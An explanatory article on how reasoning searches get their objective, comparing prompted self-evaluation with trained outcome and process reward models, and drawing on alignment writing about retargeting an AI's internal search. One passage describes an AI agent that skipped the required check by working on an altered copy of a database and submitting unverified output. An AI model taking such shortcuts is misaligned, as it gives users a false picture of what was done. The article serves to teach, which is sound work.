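# Prompted self-evaluation and trained process reward models: where a reasoning search keeps its objective

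## What does it mean to give a search an objective, and to change it?

A language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is given the text so far, picking one, and repeating. A reasoning search samples many continuations from the model and keeps the ones that look best by some standard, called its objective. This method suits problems where a single attempt often fails but a good attempt is easier to recognise than to produce, as in mathematics, puzzles and programming.

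Two designs can supply the standard for grading candidates. In one, a language model grades them by following written instructions on what to look for. In the other, engineers train a grading model on reasoning that people or programs have labelled good or bad. Changing the objective seems to take a new sentence in the first design and a new training run in the second. How far that contrast holds depends on what counts as the objective of a search and what counts as changing it.

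### The parts of a reasoning search

Suppose the task is to combine 2, 4, 6 and 8, using each number once, to make 24. A language model, here called the proposer, writes some possible first steps. It might multiply 2 by 6, which leaves 4, 8 and 12. It might also multiply 6 by 8, which leaves 2, 4 and 48, or subtract 6 from 8, which leaves 2, 2 and 4.

A scorer then gives each of these positions a number. A good scorer rates the first two high, since 4 + 8 + 12 = 24 and 48 ÷ (4 − 2) = 24, and the third low, because 2, 2 and 4 can't make more than 16. A selection rule, which is a few lines of ordinary code, then uses the scores to choose which positions to keep. If the rule is "keep the best two", the search drops the third position, the proposer writes next steps from the other two, and the cycle repeats until the search holds finished answers such as 2 × 6 + 4 + 8 and 6 × 8 ÷ (4 − 2).

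Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. In best-of-n, the simplest selection rule, the proposer writes *n* complete answers and the code returns the one with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search is more elaborate. It spends most of its samples on branches that have scored well so far, but still tries some neglected ones. All of these rules compare scores, and nothing in them is specific to 24 or to arithmetic, so the goal affects the search only through the scorer.

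Real scorers make mistakes. If this one marked 48 down as too large to be useful, the search would lose every solution that passes through 6 × 8, whatever its designers intended. So it helps to distinguish the objective the designers wrote down from the effective objective, which is the ranking of answers the whole system acts on, errors included.

### Prompt, weights and fine-tuning

An engineer can change a language model's behaviour by changing its weights or its prompt. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that the program multiplies and adds to turn text into predictions. Training sets them. In deep learning, as *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* puts it, engineers specify a mathematical function that encodes the goal. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, to improve that function's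 value. The weights normally stay fixed after training.

The prompt is text that the model receives at the time of use. It doesn't change the weights, it affects the model only while it is in the input, and anyone can replace it by typing a new one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later use, but it also requires data and computing time and can disturb abilities the model had before.

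A prompted scorer is a language model that grades reasoning by following instructions in its prompt, without having been trained to grade. When the same model also proposes the reasoning, this is called self-evaluation. A trained verifier is a model whose weights have been fitted to labelled reasoning so that it outputs a score. Trained verifiers include outcome reward models, which score a whole answer, usually by whether the final result is right, and process reward models, which score each step.

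### "Just retarget the search"

The idea of retargeting comes from a debate about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) complained that researchers kept proposing elaborate alignment schemes and then adding that each would work better with good interpretability tools, which help people work out what happens inside a neural network. He argued that with such tools they could skip the schemes and "just retarget the search".

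The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) reports as the claim that many kinds of cognitive system will learn roughly the same high-level abstractions. If that is right, a capable network will contain an internal concept for something worth aiming at, perhaps human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a readiness to accept correction). The second assumption is that training has produced a general-purpose search process somewhere inside the network.

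In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth explains why training might produce a search process that accepts many goals, using an argument from an earlier paper, *Risks From Learned Optimization*. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a network that has to handle a wide variety of problems needs less room to store one procedure for working out responses than to store a response for each problem. Search can also be reused on its own subproblems. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, and the same procedure can find those if it accepts new endpoints. A search process that accepts many goals therefore takes less room to encode than a collection of searches with their goals built in.

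Given both assumptions, the recipe has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for whatever satisfies the concept.

Wentworth holds that writing a target directly into a system's search process removes one half of the alignment problem. Researchers commonly divide the problem into outer alignment, choosing a target whose pursuit would turn out well, and inner alignment, making sure the trained system pursues that target and not some other goal that was also rewarded in training. The inner problem exists because training shapes goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, so writing in the target directly avoids it. The outer problem remains because someone still has to pick the target, and Wentworth thinks that a slightly wrong target would be fatal in a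 superintelligent system.

He also concedes that engineers would probably have to compose the target in the network's own concept-language, since they might not find it there already. They might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is still half-formed. He acknowledges that either assumption could fail, but suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That reply depends on the conjecture that dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search. Retargeting the search is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research programme.

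A small experiment shows how the second assumption can fail. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) examined a network of about five million weights that had learned to play a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The researcher first looked for goals in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. Simple classifiers could predict from the activations what the agent would gather or craft next, but classifiers given only the game's raw observations did about as well. Pushing the activations in the directions found by the activation classifiers did not make the agent pursue anything new.

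Fine-tuning worked better. The researcher gave copies of the agent 50 million more steps of play under altered rewards. One copy, for example, was rewarded only for killing cows, and another only for gathering coal. Copying only the most-changed weights (between 500 and 50,000 of the five million) into the original agent was enough to match the fine-tuned copy at its new task. The researcher took this as evidence that the agent had goal-specific reflexes, with separate groups of weights for separate goals and no single place where an arbitrary goal could be inserted. This is preliminary work on one agent in one game, so it tells us little about large language models, but it does show that a system can respond to new training without containing a search whose objective could be changed.

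### When the search is ordinary code

Wentworth meant a search that happens inside a network. The reasoning searches described above happen largely outside it, in a program that somebody wrote, so different parts of his recipe are hard. The second of his three steps takes no work, because the search process is in a file and nobody needs interpretability tools to find it. The third seems to take almost no work, because the search is already known to accept different goals. Its selection rule will run with any replacement scorer that returns a number.

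The target still has to be put into the scorer, which is itself a neural network. With a prompted scorer, an engineer writes the target in English and relies on the model to have the right concept for the words, which is a more modest version of Wentworth's first assumption. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) groups his proposal with language-model agents whose goals people state in plain language, because both select a goal from representations that a system has already learned. Reinforcement learning instead tries to create the goal by rewarding examples. The essay compares the two approaches to ways of explaining kindness to an alien. One can show it many instances of people being kind and hope it draws the right lesson, or, if it has some grasp of a shared language, use the word. Fitting a verifier to labelled reasoning resembles the first method, and prompting a scorer resembles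 the second.

The essay also warns that a concept that fits familiar cases may fail in very different ones, and naming the concept does not remove that risk. The scorer therefore has a version of the inner problem. An instruction to prefer elegant proofs does not guarantee that the scores will favor them, just as a reward does not guarantee which goal an agent learns.

The kind of search also differs. In his follow-up, Wentworth stressed that by search he meant something closer to how a person plans a shopping trip than to "babble and prune", his name for generating whole candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. The person settles the tightest constraint first, the free slots in the calendar, then chooses a shop that fits, and rarely draws up a complete plan only to reject it. A reasoning search with a proposer and a scorer is much closer to babble and prune. That makes its objective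 easy to change by changing the scorer, though Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the original post that when a system considers only a limited number of plans, the result depends mostly on which plans it generated.

### A definition one can check

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) defined retargetability mathematically in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to explain why agents with very different goals might all tend to keep their options open, but the definition is useful without the rest of their argument.

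It starts from a decision-maker *f* and a set Θ of parameter settings, where a parameter is whatever one can adjust from outside. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of possible outcomes, and write *f*(*A* | θ) for the probability that the decision lands in *A* when the parameter is θ. Let φ be a permutation, a rule that rearranges the parameter, for instance by swapping two of its entries. Then *f* is retargetable from *A* to *B* if there is one φ such that, for every θ in Θ,

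$$f(B \mid \theta) < f(A \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

Whenever the decision-maker favours *A*, in other words, applying φ to its parameter makes it favour *B*.

Their example is Pac-Man at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. *A* contains only death, *B* contains the two fruits, and the parameter lists the utility of each outcome. With utilities of 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, an agent that maximises utility goes left. If the values of death and the cherry are swapped, the same agent goes right. The swap sends the agent right for every list in which death has the highest utility, so the agent is retargetable from *A* to *B*. By contrast, a function they call "stubborn" returns 1 for *A* and 0 for anything else whatever the parameter is, so rearranging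 the parameter never changes its decision.

The definition also applies to the number puzzle. Let *A* contain the answer 6 × 8 ÷ (4 − 2) and *B* the answer 2 × 6 + 4 + 8, which has no brackets. Let the parameter be the instruction given to the scorer, either "prefer the longest correct answer" or "prefer the shortest correct answer", and let φ swap the two. If the scores follow the instruction, the search returns the bracketed answer under the first and the plain one under the second, so it is retargetable from *A* to *B*. If the scorer gives the bracketed answer the higher score under both instructions, the search is not retargetable from *A* to *B*, however carefully the prompt is worded.

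The definition is easy to satisfy in some respects. A decision-maker that picks among Pac-Man's three outcomes at random satisfies it trivially, because it never favours death over the two fruits together and so there is nothing to test. A shift from 51 per cent for *A* to 49 per cent counts as much as a complete reversal. Retargetability can also hold in only one direction. The Pac-Man agent is retargetable from death to fruit but not from fruit to death, because with two fruits and one death no single rearrangement turns every preference for fruit into a preference for death. The definition also does not account for how much work it takes to apply φ, which may mean editing a line of text or collecting a new set of labels.

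The most important point for comparing scorers is that a system is retargetable only with respect to a chosen parameter. Turner and Tadepalli usually consider a training process, where the parameter is the reward function and the result is a trained agent. On that reading, a finished verifier could be hard to retarget by changing its prompt, while the process that produced it is retargetable by changing its labels. People who disagree about whether trained verifiers are rigid or flexible may have different parameters in mind.

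### A new problem or a new standard

Even with the parameter fixed, "changing what the search looks for" can mean two different things. Suppose the puzzle asks for 30 instead of 24. The first step that looked promising, 2 × 6, is now a dead end, since 4, 8 and 12 cannot make 30. Starting with 4 × 6 works, because 24 + 8 − 2 = 30. The scores and proposals have to change, but a good answer is still a correct one. This is a change of task instance, the particular problem that the search receives.

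If we return to 24 and ask for the shortest correct answer instead of any correct answer, the problem and the candidates stay the same, but their ranking changes. Before, 2 × 6 + 4 + 8 and 6 × 8 ÷ (4 − 2) were equally good, and now the first is better. This is a change of criterion, the standard by which the search scores candidates across problems. We can tell the two kinds of change apart by holding the problem fixed and asking whether the same answers should now be ranked differently. If they should, the criterion has changed.

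Wentworth illustrates retargetability with a route-finding algorithm that can take any start and end point on a map. A new pair of endpoints is a new task instance, since the algorithm still looks for a short route. A commenter under Wentworth's original post imagined a new criterion, in which Stockfish, a strong chess program, is asked to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in the game instead of trying to win. The best move in the same position would often differ, and the commenter doubted that heuristics built for winning would help much in finding it.

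Let *x* be the problem, *y* a candidate answer, *c* a criterion in words and *w* the scorer's weights. A prompted scorer computes something like $s_w(y; x, c)$, with the problem and the criterion both given as text. An ordinary trained verifier computes $s_w(y; x)$. Because it takes the problem as input, it can switch from a target of 24 to a target of 30 without retraining, at least if its training covered similar problems. But its criterion came from the training labels and is now part of *w*, so evidence that it handles new problems is not evidence that anyone can give it a new criterion.

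The two designs can be mixed. Someone might add the new criterion to the problem statement, for example by asking for "the shortest way to make 24", and pass that to a verifier trained only on right and wrong answers. We would need an experiment to find out whether its scores would then favour shorter answers. A criterion written as text can also end up in the weights. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write the criteria for a model's output in natural language, as *Goals selected from learned knowledge* notes, and then train the model to meet them. An instructable reward model partly combines the two designs, because it is a verifier trained to follow a criterion given in the prompt.

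Which parts of a reasoning search determine its effective objective, given that the proposer, scorer and selection rule all affect the final answer? And when the aim is to change the criterion and not just the problem, is retraining a verifier a weaker kind of retargeting than rewriting a prompt, or the same kind requiring more work?

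## How does a search work when a prompted language model scores the steps?

The puzzle of making 24 from four numbers is also the standard illustration of a search with a prompted scorer. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, a single language model proposes the arithmetic steps and scores them, without being trained for either task. The method's public code, *tree of thought llm* (Yao, 2023), includes a sample run on the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10 using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

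### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

At the start of each round, the code inserts the current numbers into a propose prompt. The model replies with a list of possible next steps, each showing one operation and the numbers that remain. One possible step for this hand is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 5, 6 and 6.

The code then inserts each set of remaining numbers into a second prompt, the value prompt, which asks whether those numbers can still reach 24. The model tries some combinations in writing and ends with a verdict of "sure", "likely" or "impossible". For 5, 6 and 6, it should find 5 × 6 − 6 = 24 and write "sure". The value prompt includes worked examples of this procedure. A re-implementation on Wolfram Cloud uses eight examples, and in that version "likely" means that the numbers can get close to 24. Its developer warns that the verdicts are a rough heuristic and that the model may make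 mistakes.

A small table in the code converts each verdict into a number for the selection rule. In the sample run, the code collects three verdicts for each position and adds up their values, so the choice of values affects which positions score highest. Suppose "sure" is worth 20, "likely" 1 and "impossible" almost nothing. A position with one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts then scores about 20, while a position with three "likely" verdicts scores 3. If the values were 3, 2 and 1, the same positions would score 5 and 6. The first table favours positions that looked solved at least once over positions that looked promising every time, and the second does the opposite.

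The code keeps the five positions with the highest totals, however low, and sends them back to the propose prompt. Each step leaves one fewer number, so a game that starts with four numbers takes three rounds. The sample run reaches 24 with 10 − 4 = 6, then 5 × 6 = 30, then 30 − 6 = 24.

GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts solved 74 per cent of 100 puzzles. With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its intermediate steps once and can't backtrack, it solved 4 per cent. Yao later reran the search and got 69 per cent. He attributed the difference to randomness in the model's sampling, and it is small compared with the 70-point gap between the methods. The comparison doesn't control for computation, though, since the search calls the model many times per puzzle. These results are also from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

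Sharon's survey maps the many variants of Tree of Thoughts onto classical heuristic search, in which a program explores states and generates the successors of each one. Here the states are the sets of remaining numbers, and the propose prompt generates the successors. In classical search, a programmer usually had to write the heuristic, an estimate of how promising a state is, by hand for each kind of problem. The value prompt replaces the handwritten heuristic with a question in English.

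### Changing 24 to 30

Yao describes adding a new task to the code as writing a task file with its data and writing the task's prompts. The file that runs the search can stay as it is. But the target number appears in several places, and an engineer who wants to change it from 24 to 30 has to check each one.

| Place | What it holds | Edit for a target of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | The goal of making 24 from the given numbers | Change the number |
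| Propose prompt | Examples of legal moves, and the goal if the engineer chose to state it | None, unless it mentions 24 |
| Value prompt: question | Whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 | Change the number |
| Value prompt: worked examples | Sample positions with verdicts that are right for 24 | Redo the arithmetic and the verdicts |
| Conversion table | Values for "sure", "likely" and "impossible" | None |
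| Beam search | The rule of keeping the five highest totals | None |
| Puzzle list and final check | Hands that can make 24, and a test for 24 | Choose new hands and change the test |

When the target changes from 24 to 30, the worked examples in the prompt need the most care. An example that marks 4 and 6 as "sure" because 4 × 6 = 24 is now wrong, and so is one that marks 5 and 6 as "impossible", since 5 × 6 = 30. If an engineer changes the question but forgets the examples, the prompt has a target of 30 and examples for 24, and only an experiment could show which target the model would follow.

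The puzzle list is easy to overlook because the model never receives it as a list. According to 4nums' *How many different situations are there?*, a page on a website devoted to the puzzle, 1,362 of the 1,820 possible hands can make 24. Some of those hands can't make 30. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 can make at most 24, with (1 + 1 + 1) × 8.

The sample hand, however, can make either target, since 10 × (4 + 5 − 6) = 30. The good first steps differ, because 10 − 4 = 6 can lead only to 24 and 4 + 5 = 9 only to 30. If the model judges both steps correctly after the edits, the same beam search now keeps the position after 4 + 5 = 9, which it used to drop, and drops the one after 10 − 4 = 6.

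All this changes only the task instance. Changing the criterion would take more work. Suppose the target stays at 24 but the search should prefer answers with few brackets. The three verdicts describe whether a position can reach the target, so 5, 6 and 6 counts as "sure" however many brackets the full solution uses. The value prompt also contains only the remaining numbers, which don't show how many brackets the earlier steps used. An engineer would have to include more of the reasoning in the prompt, write a new question, and probably replace the verdicts and their values.

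Tree of Thoughts has another scorer for tasks without a target that the model can check. In its creative-writing task, the model compares several candidates and votes for the best one, so the prompt can directly state what makes one candidate better than another.

### Reading the probability of "Yes"

The second common method of prompted scoring uses the probability of a "Yes" as the score. The code ends a prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer is correct, and reads the probability that the model's next token would be "Yes". This score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it is finer than a verdict in words, and the model doesn't have to write out a judgement.

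Many systems of this kind descend from Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the method of *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). In RAP, one language model acts as both the agent, which proposes a reasoning step, and the world model, which predicts the resulting state. In a mathematics problem, that state means the new conclusions that follow from a derivation. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) points out that the model simulates the whole trace, with no outside environment to correct it. Because the model can simulate future states, a planning algorithm such as Monte Carlo tree search can compare several lines of reasoning before it commits to one.

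One of RAP's rewards is computed without asking the model a question. In Blocksworld, a planning test in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, the code shows the model some solved examples and then computes the log probability that the model gives to a candidate action in the current state. An action scores well if the model was already likely to choose it. The prompt doesn't state a criterion for this score, but the solved examples imply one, and the model's weights determine how it extends to new cases, so changing what this reward favors would mean replacing the examples.

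Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *VReST*, use the yes-or-no question in a search over problems that combine text and images, and they base their reward on RAP's. The model breaks a problem into sub-questions and answers them one at a time. After each step, the code puts two questions to the same model: whether the sub-questions so far are useful, and whether the latest answer is correct. With $R_1$ as the probability of "Yes" to the first question and $R_2$ as the probability of "Yes" to the second, the score of the step is

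$$R = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

This is the geometric mean, which drops further than an ordinary average when one component is weak. If the sub-questions look useful (0.9) but the answer looks wrong (0.1), the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search as the selection rule, and it uses scores differently from a beam. A beam needs only their order. The tree search also depends on their size, because it chooses which branch *v* to explore next by the highest value of

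$$R(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p(v))}{N(v)}},$$

where *R*(*v*) is the branch's average reward so far, *N*(*v*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *p*(*v*) is its parent, and *c* is a constant, here 1. The second term is a bonus for neglected branches. Suppose the search has visited a parent eight times, six of them through a branch with reward 0.6 and two through a branch with reward 0.4. The totals are about 1.19 and 1.42, so the search goes to the weaker branch next. If the model answered "Yes" with a probability above 0.9 to nearly everything, the rewards would hardly differ, and the visit counts would decide almost every choice.

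With a small model, this search correctly answered 64.5 per cent of the visual mathematics problems in MathVista. The same model got 54.6 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.2 per cent with Tree of Thoughts. Taking the majority answer from several sampled chains gave 62.3 per cent, so most of the gain over a single chain did not require scoring.

Changing the target from 24 to 30 for this kind of scorer should take a single edit to the problem statement. The question "Is the answer correct?" refers back to the problem, so it can stay the same for every target. A new criterion, such as a preference for simple answers, goes into the question instead. The task instance and the criterion are therefore in separate pieces of text, whereas the value prompt for the Game of 24 mixes them.

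In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast this reuse of the proposer with systems that train a dedicated evaluator. Self-evaluation needs less outside data and no second model to maintain. They also distinguish rewards in reinforcement learning, which change the model's weights and so its later behaviour, from rewards in a search, which steer the work on only one problem. In a search, the prompt therefore has to supply the objective again for each new problem.

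### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applies prompted scoring to much longer pieces of work. The candidates are complete attempts at a task by AI agents, which run commands, edit files and read the results. The paper calls the record of one attempt a trajectory. The scorer reads two trajectories at a time, and the search is a version of best-of-n.

The usual way to grade such attempts is to ask a language model for a whole number, say from 1 to 5. Kwok and colleagues found that this produced ties in 27 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line. A tie gives the selection rule no basis for choosing between two attempts. The model's probabilities for each grade often contain more information than the grade it writes. Suppose it gives one attempt a 60 per cent chance of a 5 and a 40 per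 cent chance of a 4, and gives another attempt 90 and 10 per cent. Taking the most likely grade gives both attempts a 5, while taking the average grade, weighted by probability, gives them 4.6 and 4.9.

The full score of a trajectory τ on a task *x* applies this kind of averaging three times. In a single evaluation under a criterion *c*, the code takes each possible grade token *v*, multiplies the number φ(*v*) that it stands for by the probability that the model with weights θ gives it, and adds up the results:

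$$E_c = \sum_{v} \phi(v)\,p_\theta(v \mid x, c, \tau).$$

The function φ does the same job as the conversion table in Tree of Thoughts. The code repeats the evaluation *K* times and takes the mean, written $\bar{E}_c$. It then averages over the *C* separate criteria:

$$R(x,\tau) = \frac{\bar{E}_1 + \dots + \bar{E}_C}{C}.$$

Kwok and colleagues tested each of the three averages on a sample of 200 trajectories, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt got a higher score than the failed one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent with the coarsest grading scale to 77.5 per cent with 20 grades. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised it from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent. Accuracy was between 75.2 and 76.4 per cent with a single criterion, and 78.3 per cent with all three together.

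Part of the benefit comes from breaking ties, as one of their cases shows. The scorer graded two attempts at speeding up a database query 100 times. Whole grades from 1 to 5 put the correct attempt ahead 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times. Averaging the same five grades, weighted by their probabilities, picked it 69 times, and averaging over 20 grades picked it 77 times. The probabilities therefore contained information that the written grades had lost. However, averaging over 20 grades also put the wrong attempt ahead 23 times, which whole grades never did.

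The prompt template casts the model as an expert reviewer in some field, then lists the evaluation criteria, the task and the two trajectories. For coding, Kwok and colleagues fill in three criteria, each in a separate evaluation: whether the attempt meets all the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. They used the same framework on robotics videos and on tasks with simulated patient records, without training a scorer for any of them.

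The slot holds only part of the criterion. Further down, the prompt contains the instruction "Rate correctness on a 1-20 scale based on evaluation criteria", where 1 is incorrect and 20 is correct. An engineer who wrote "prefer the shortest solution" in the slot but left that line unchanged would have two standards in one prompt, much like the forgotten examples in the 24 puzzle.

Part of the criterion is also in the formula, which averages the scores with equal weight. An attempt with scores of 0.2, 1 and 1 averages 0.73, so it ranks above an attempt with 0.7 on all three. The geometric mean, as in VReST, would rank the second attempt higher, 0.70 against 0.58. If the 0.2 is for meeting the task's requirements, most people would want the second attempt, and rewording the slot would not reliably produce that choice.

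To pick a winner, the code turns the scores of two attempts into a preference. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(R(x,\tau_i)-R(x,\tau_j))\right)}.$$

Even a perfect score against the lowest possible one gives a preference of only about 0.73, so an attempt wins by building up many moderate preferences. Comparing every pair takes more compute as the number of attempts grows, so Kwok and colleagues first compare the attempts in a ring. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets any bias the model has towards one position. They then compare the rest with the leaders of that round, which serve as reference points. With 20 attempts per task and nine reference points, this method chose a successful attempt for 67.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 67.4 per cent for comparing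 all pairs, and used about a quarter fewer comparisons. A single attempt succeeded 52.6 per cent of the time.

The best result on Terminal-Bench V2 used five attempts per task from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A single attempt succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, and the scorer's choice among five succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1 per cent, because none of the five attempts worked on the remaining tasks. The scorer achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On the patient-record tasks, the scorer raised the success rate from 70.2 to 73.3 per cent.

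The method needs the model's token probabilities, which the public interfaces of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of the two attempts and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one evaluation per pair, this gave 80.1 per cent accuracy, against 74.9 per cent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades. Both models interpret the criterion in this setup, GPT-5.5 when it writes the analysis and Gemini when it grades.

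### What the prompt supplies and what the weights must supply

In all these systems, the prompt contains the problem, the criterion, the rating scale and sometimes a few examples. The ability to apply the criterion to a candidate has to come from the model's weights. For example, asking "Can 5, 6 and 6 reach 24?" is useful only if the model can do the arithmetic. Eight worked examples show the model how to set out its attempt and when to write "likely", but they don't cover the thousands of positions it may have to judge.

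The database case shows how much a model's judgment can depend on its weights. The task was to make a slow query faster without changing its output. The correct agent waited about five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent gave up waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy, and used it to produce the output for comparison. It never checked its new query against the original on the real database, and its answer failed the hidden test. The coding criteria don't mention copied databases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still identified the fault, and in one of its written analyses it described the altered copy as violating an implicit constraint of the task.

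But the model also described the difference between the two attempts in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner", which is why whole grades tied so often. The weights determined both whether the scorer detected the fault and how much the fault counted. Repeating the evaluation can't correct such a misjudgement because, as Kwok and colleagues note, averaging more evaluations reduces the random variation in a score but not its bias.

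An engineer can try to make the fault count for more by adding a sentence to the criteria, and that may work if the model can already judge reliably what the sentence describes. If it can't, no error message will appear. A model that can't tell which of two proofs a specialist would find more natural will still assign probabilities to the grades from 1 to 20, and the search will return the proof with the higher average grade.

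## How does a search work when a trained verifier scores the steps?

A prompted scorer gets its criterion from text and uses its weights to apply it. A trained verifier gets its criterion from labelled examples, and training adjusts its weights to match its scores to the labels as closely as possible. Errors in the labels also affect the weights, so the first thing to check about any verifier is where its labels came from.

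### Labels from the final answer

The cheapest label comes from checking the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used it on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Their method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the training problems so that it can write solutions. This model is the proposer.
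2. Have the proposer write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems. A program marks each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second language model, the verifier, on these roughly 750,000 marked solutions.

The proposer trains for only two passes through the problems, because after that its solutions become less varied, and the verifier needs varied examples to learn from. For a new problem, the search is best-of-n: it samples 100 solutions and keeps the one that this outcome reward model scores highest. With this search, models of 6 billion weights did slightly better on GSM8K than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion weights that answered once.

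To produce a score, the verifier uses one special token in its vocabulary. The code takes the number that the model computes for this token, rescales it and treats the result as the score. With *r* for a score between 0 and 1 and *y* for the label, the usual training loss for a verifier is the binary cross-entropy

$$\ell(r,y) = -\left[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

If the label is 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1. If the label is 0, these losses swap. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Suppose the data contain many solutions that the verifier can't tell apart, and a share *q* of them have the label 1. Their average loss is lowest when they all get the score *r* = *q*. A well-trained verifier's score therefore estimates how often similar solutions were labeled 1. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference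 between score and label, whose average is also lowest at *r* = *q*, and found that switching to cross-entropy made almost no difference.

In this method the label depends only on the final answer, so the score estimates the chance that the answer is right, not that the reasoning is sound. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets a label of 1, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a verifier could be much smaller than the proposer and still work well, which suggested to them that it often relied on rough cues in the solutions instead of checking them thoroughly.

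The verifier also produces a score after every token of the solution, and training pushes all these scores towards the label of the whole solution. Partway through, the ideal score is an estimate of how often solutions that begin this way end with the right answer. Although the search uses only the score after the last token, this version eventually overtook a verifier with a single score at the end, after learning more slowly at first.

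### Labels from people

A wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning failed. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so scoring a whole solution 0 gives little information. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues therefore had people label individual steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The problems came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

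Lightman and colleagues define these labels in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is valid but a poor idea. Under the stricter labelling instructions, a positive step must be correct, reasonable, easy to check and make progress towards the solution. A neutral step meets all of these conditions except progress, and everything else is negative. Anyone training on the labels therefore has to know whether the labellers took "positive" to mean sound or both sound and useful.

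The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. During collection, the team retrained its verifier several times and gave labellers solutions that had high scores but wrong final answers, since the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. The solutions are therefore not a random sample. Only about 14 per cent of them ended in a correct answer, although 73 per cent of the labelled steps were correct.

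A process reward model trained on such data makes a prediction after each step. With two kinds of label and *K* labelled steps, its loss is the same cross-entropy as before, added up over the steps:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell(r_i, y_i).$$

With three kinds of label, the model predicts a probability for each, and training raises the probability of the label the person chose. The loss for a wrong solution now contains much more information. If the first negative label is on step 5, the verifier gets four examples of good steps and the exact location of a bad one.

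The test used 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. The proposer wrote 1,860 solutions to each, and the solution that the process model scored highest was correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems. An outcome model did only a little better than a majority vote among the answers, and the process model's lead over it grew with the number of solutions. But the outcome model had trained on a set about ten times larger that consisted of random samples, while the process model had trained on the hand-picked mistakes.

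Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, with the large process model labelling them instead of people. Labels on steps still worked better than labels on whole solutions. Using identical solutions controls for differences in the data, but the result depends on how well the large model imitates human labellers.

### Labels from continuations

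Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates the labels automatically. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks each final answer. The soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

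In the puzzle of making 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 8, no continuation of the step 8 − 6 = 2 can succeed, so both labels are 0. The step 6 × 8 = 48 can succeed, through 48 ÷ (4 − 2). If one of eight continuations reaches 24, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. If none does, both labels are 0, even though the step is part of a correct solution. The labels depend on both the step and the completer's ability. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers, and completers trained on better data, produced more accurate labels.

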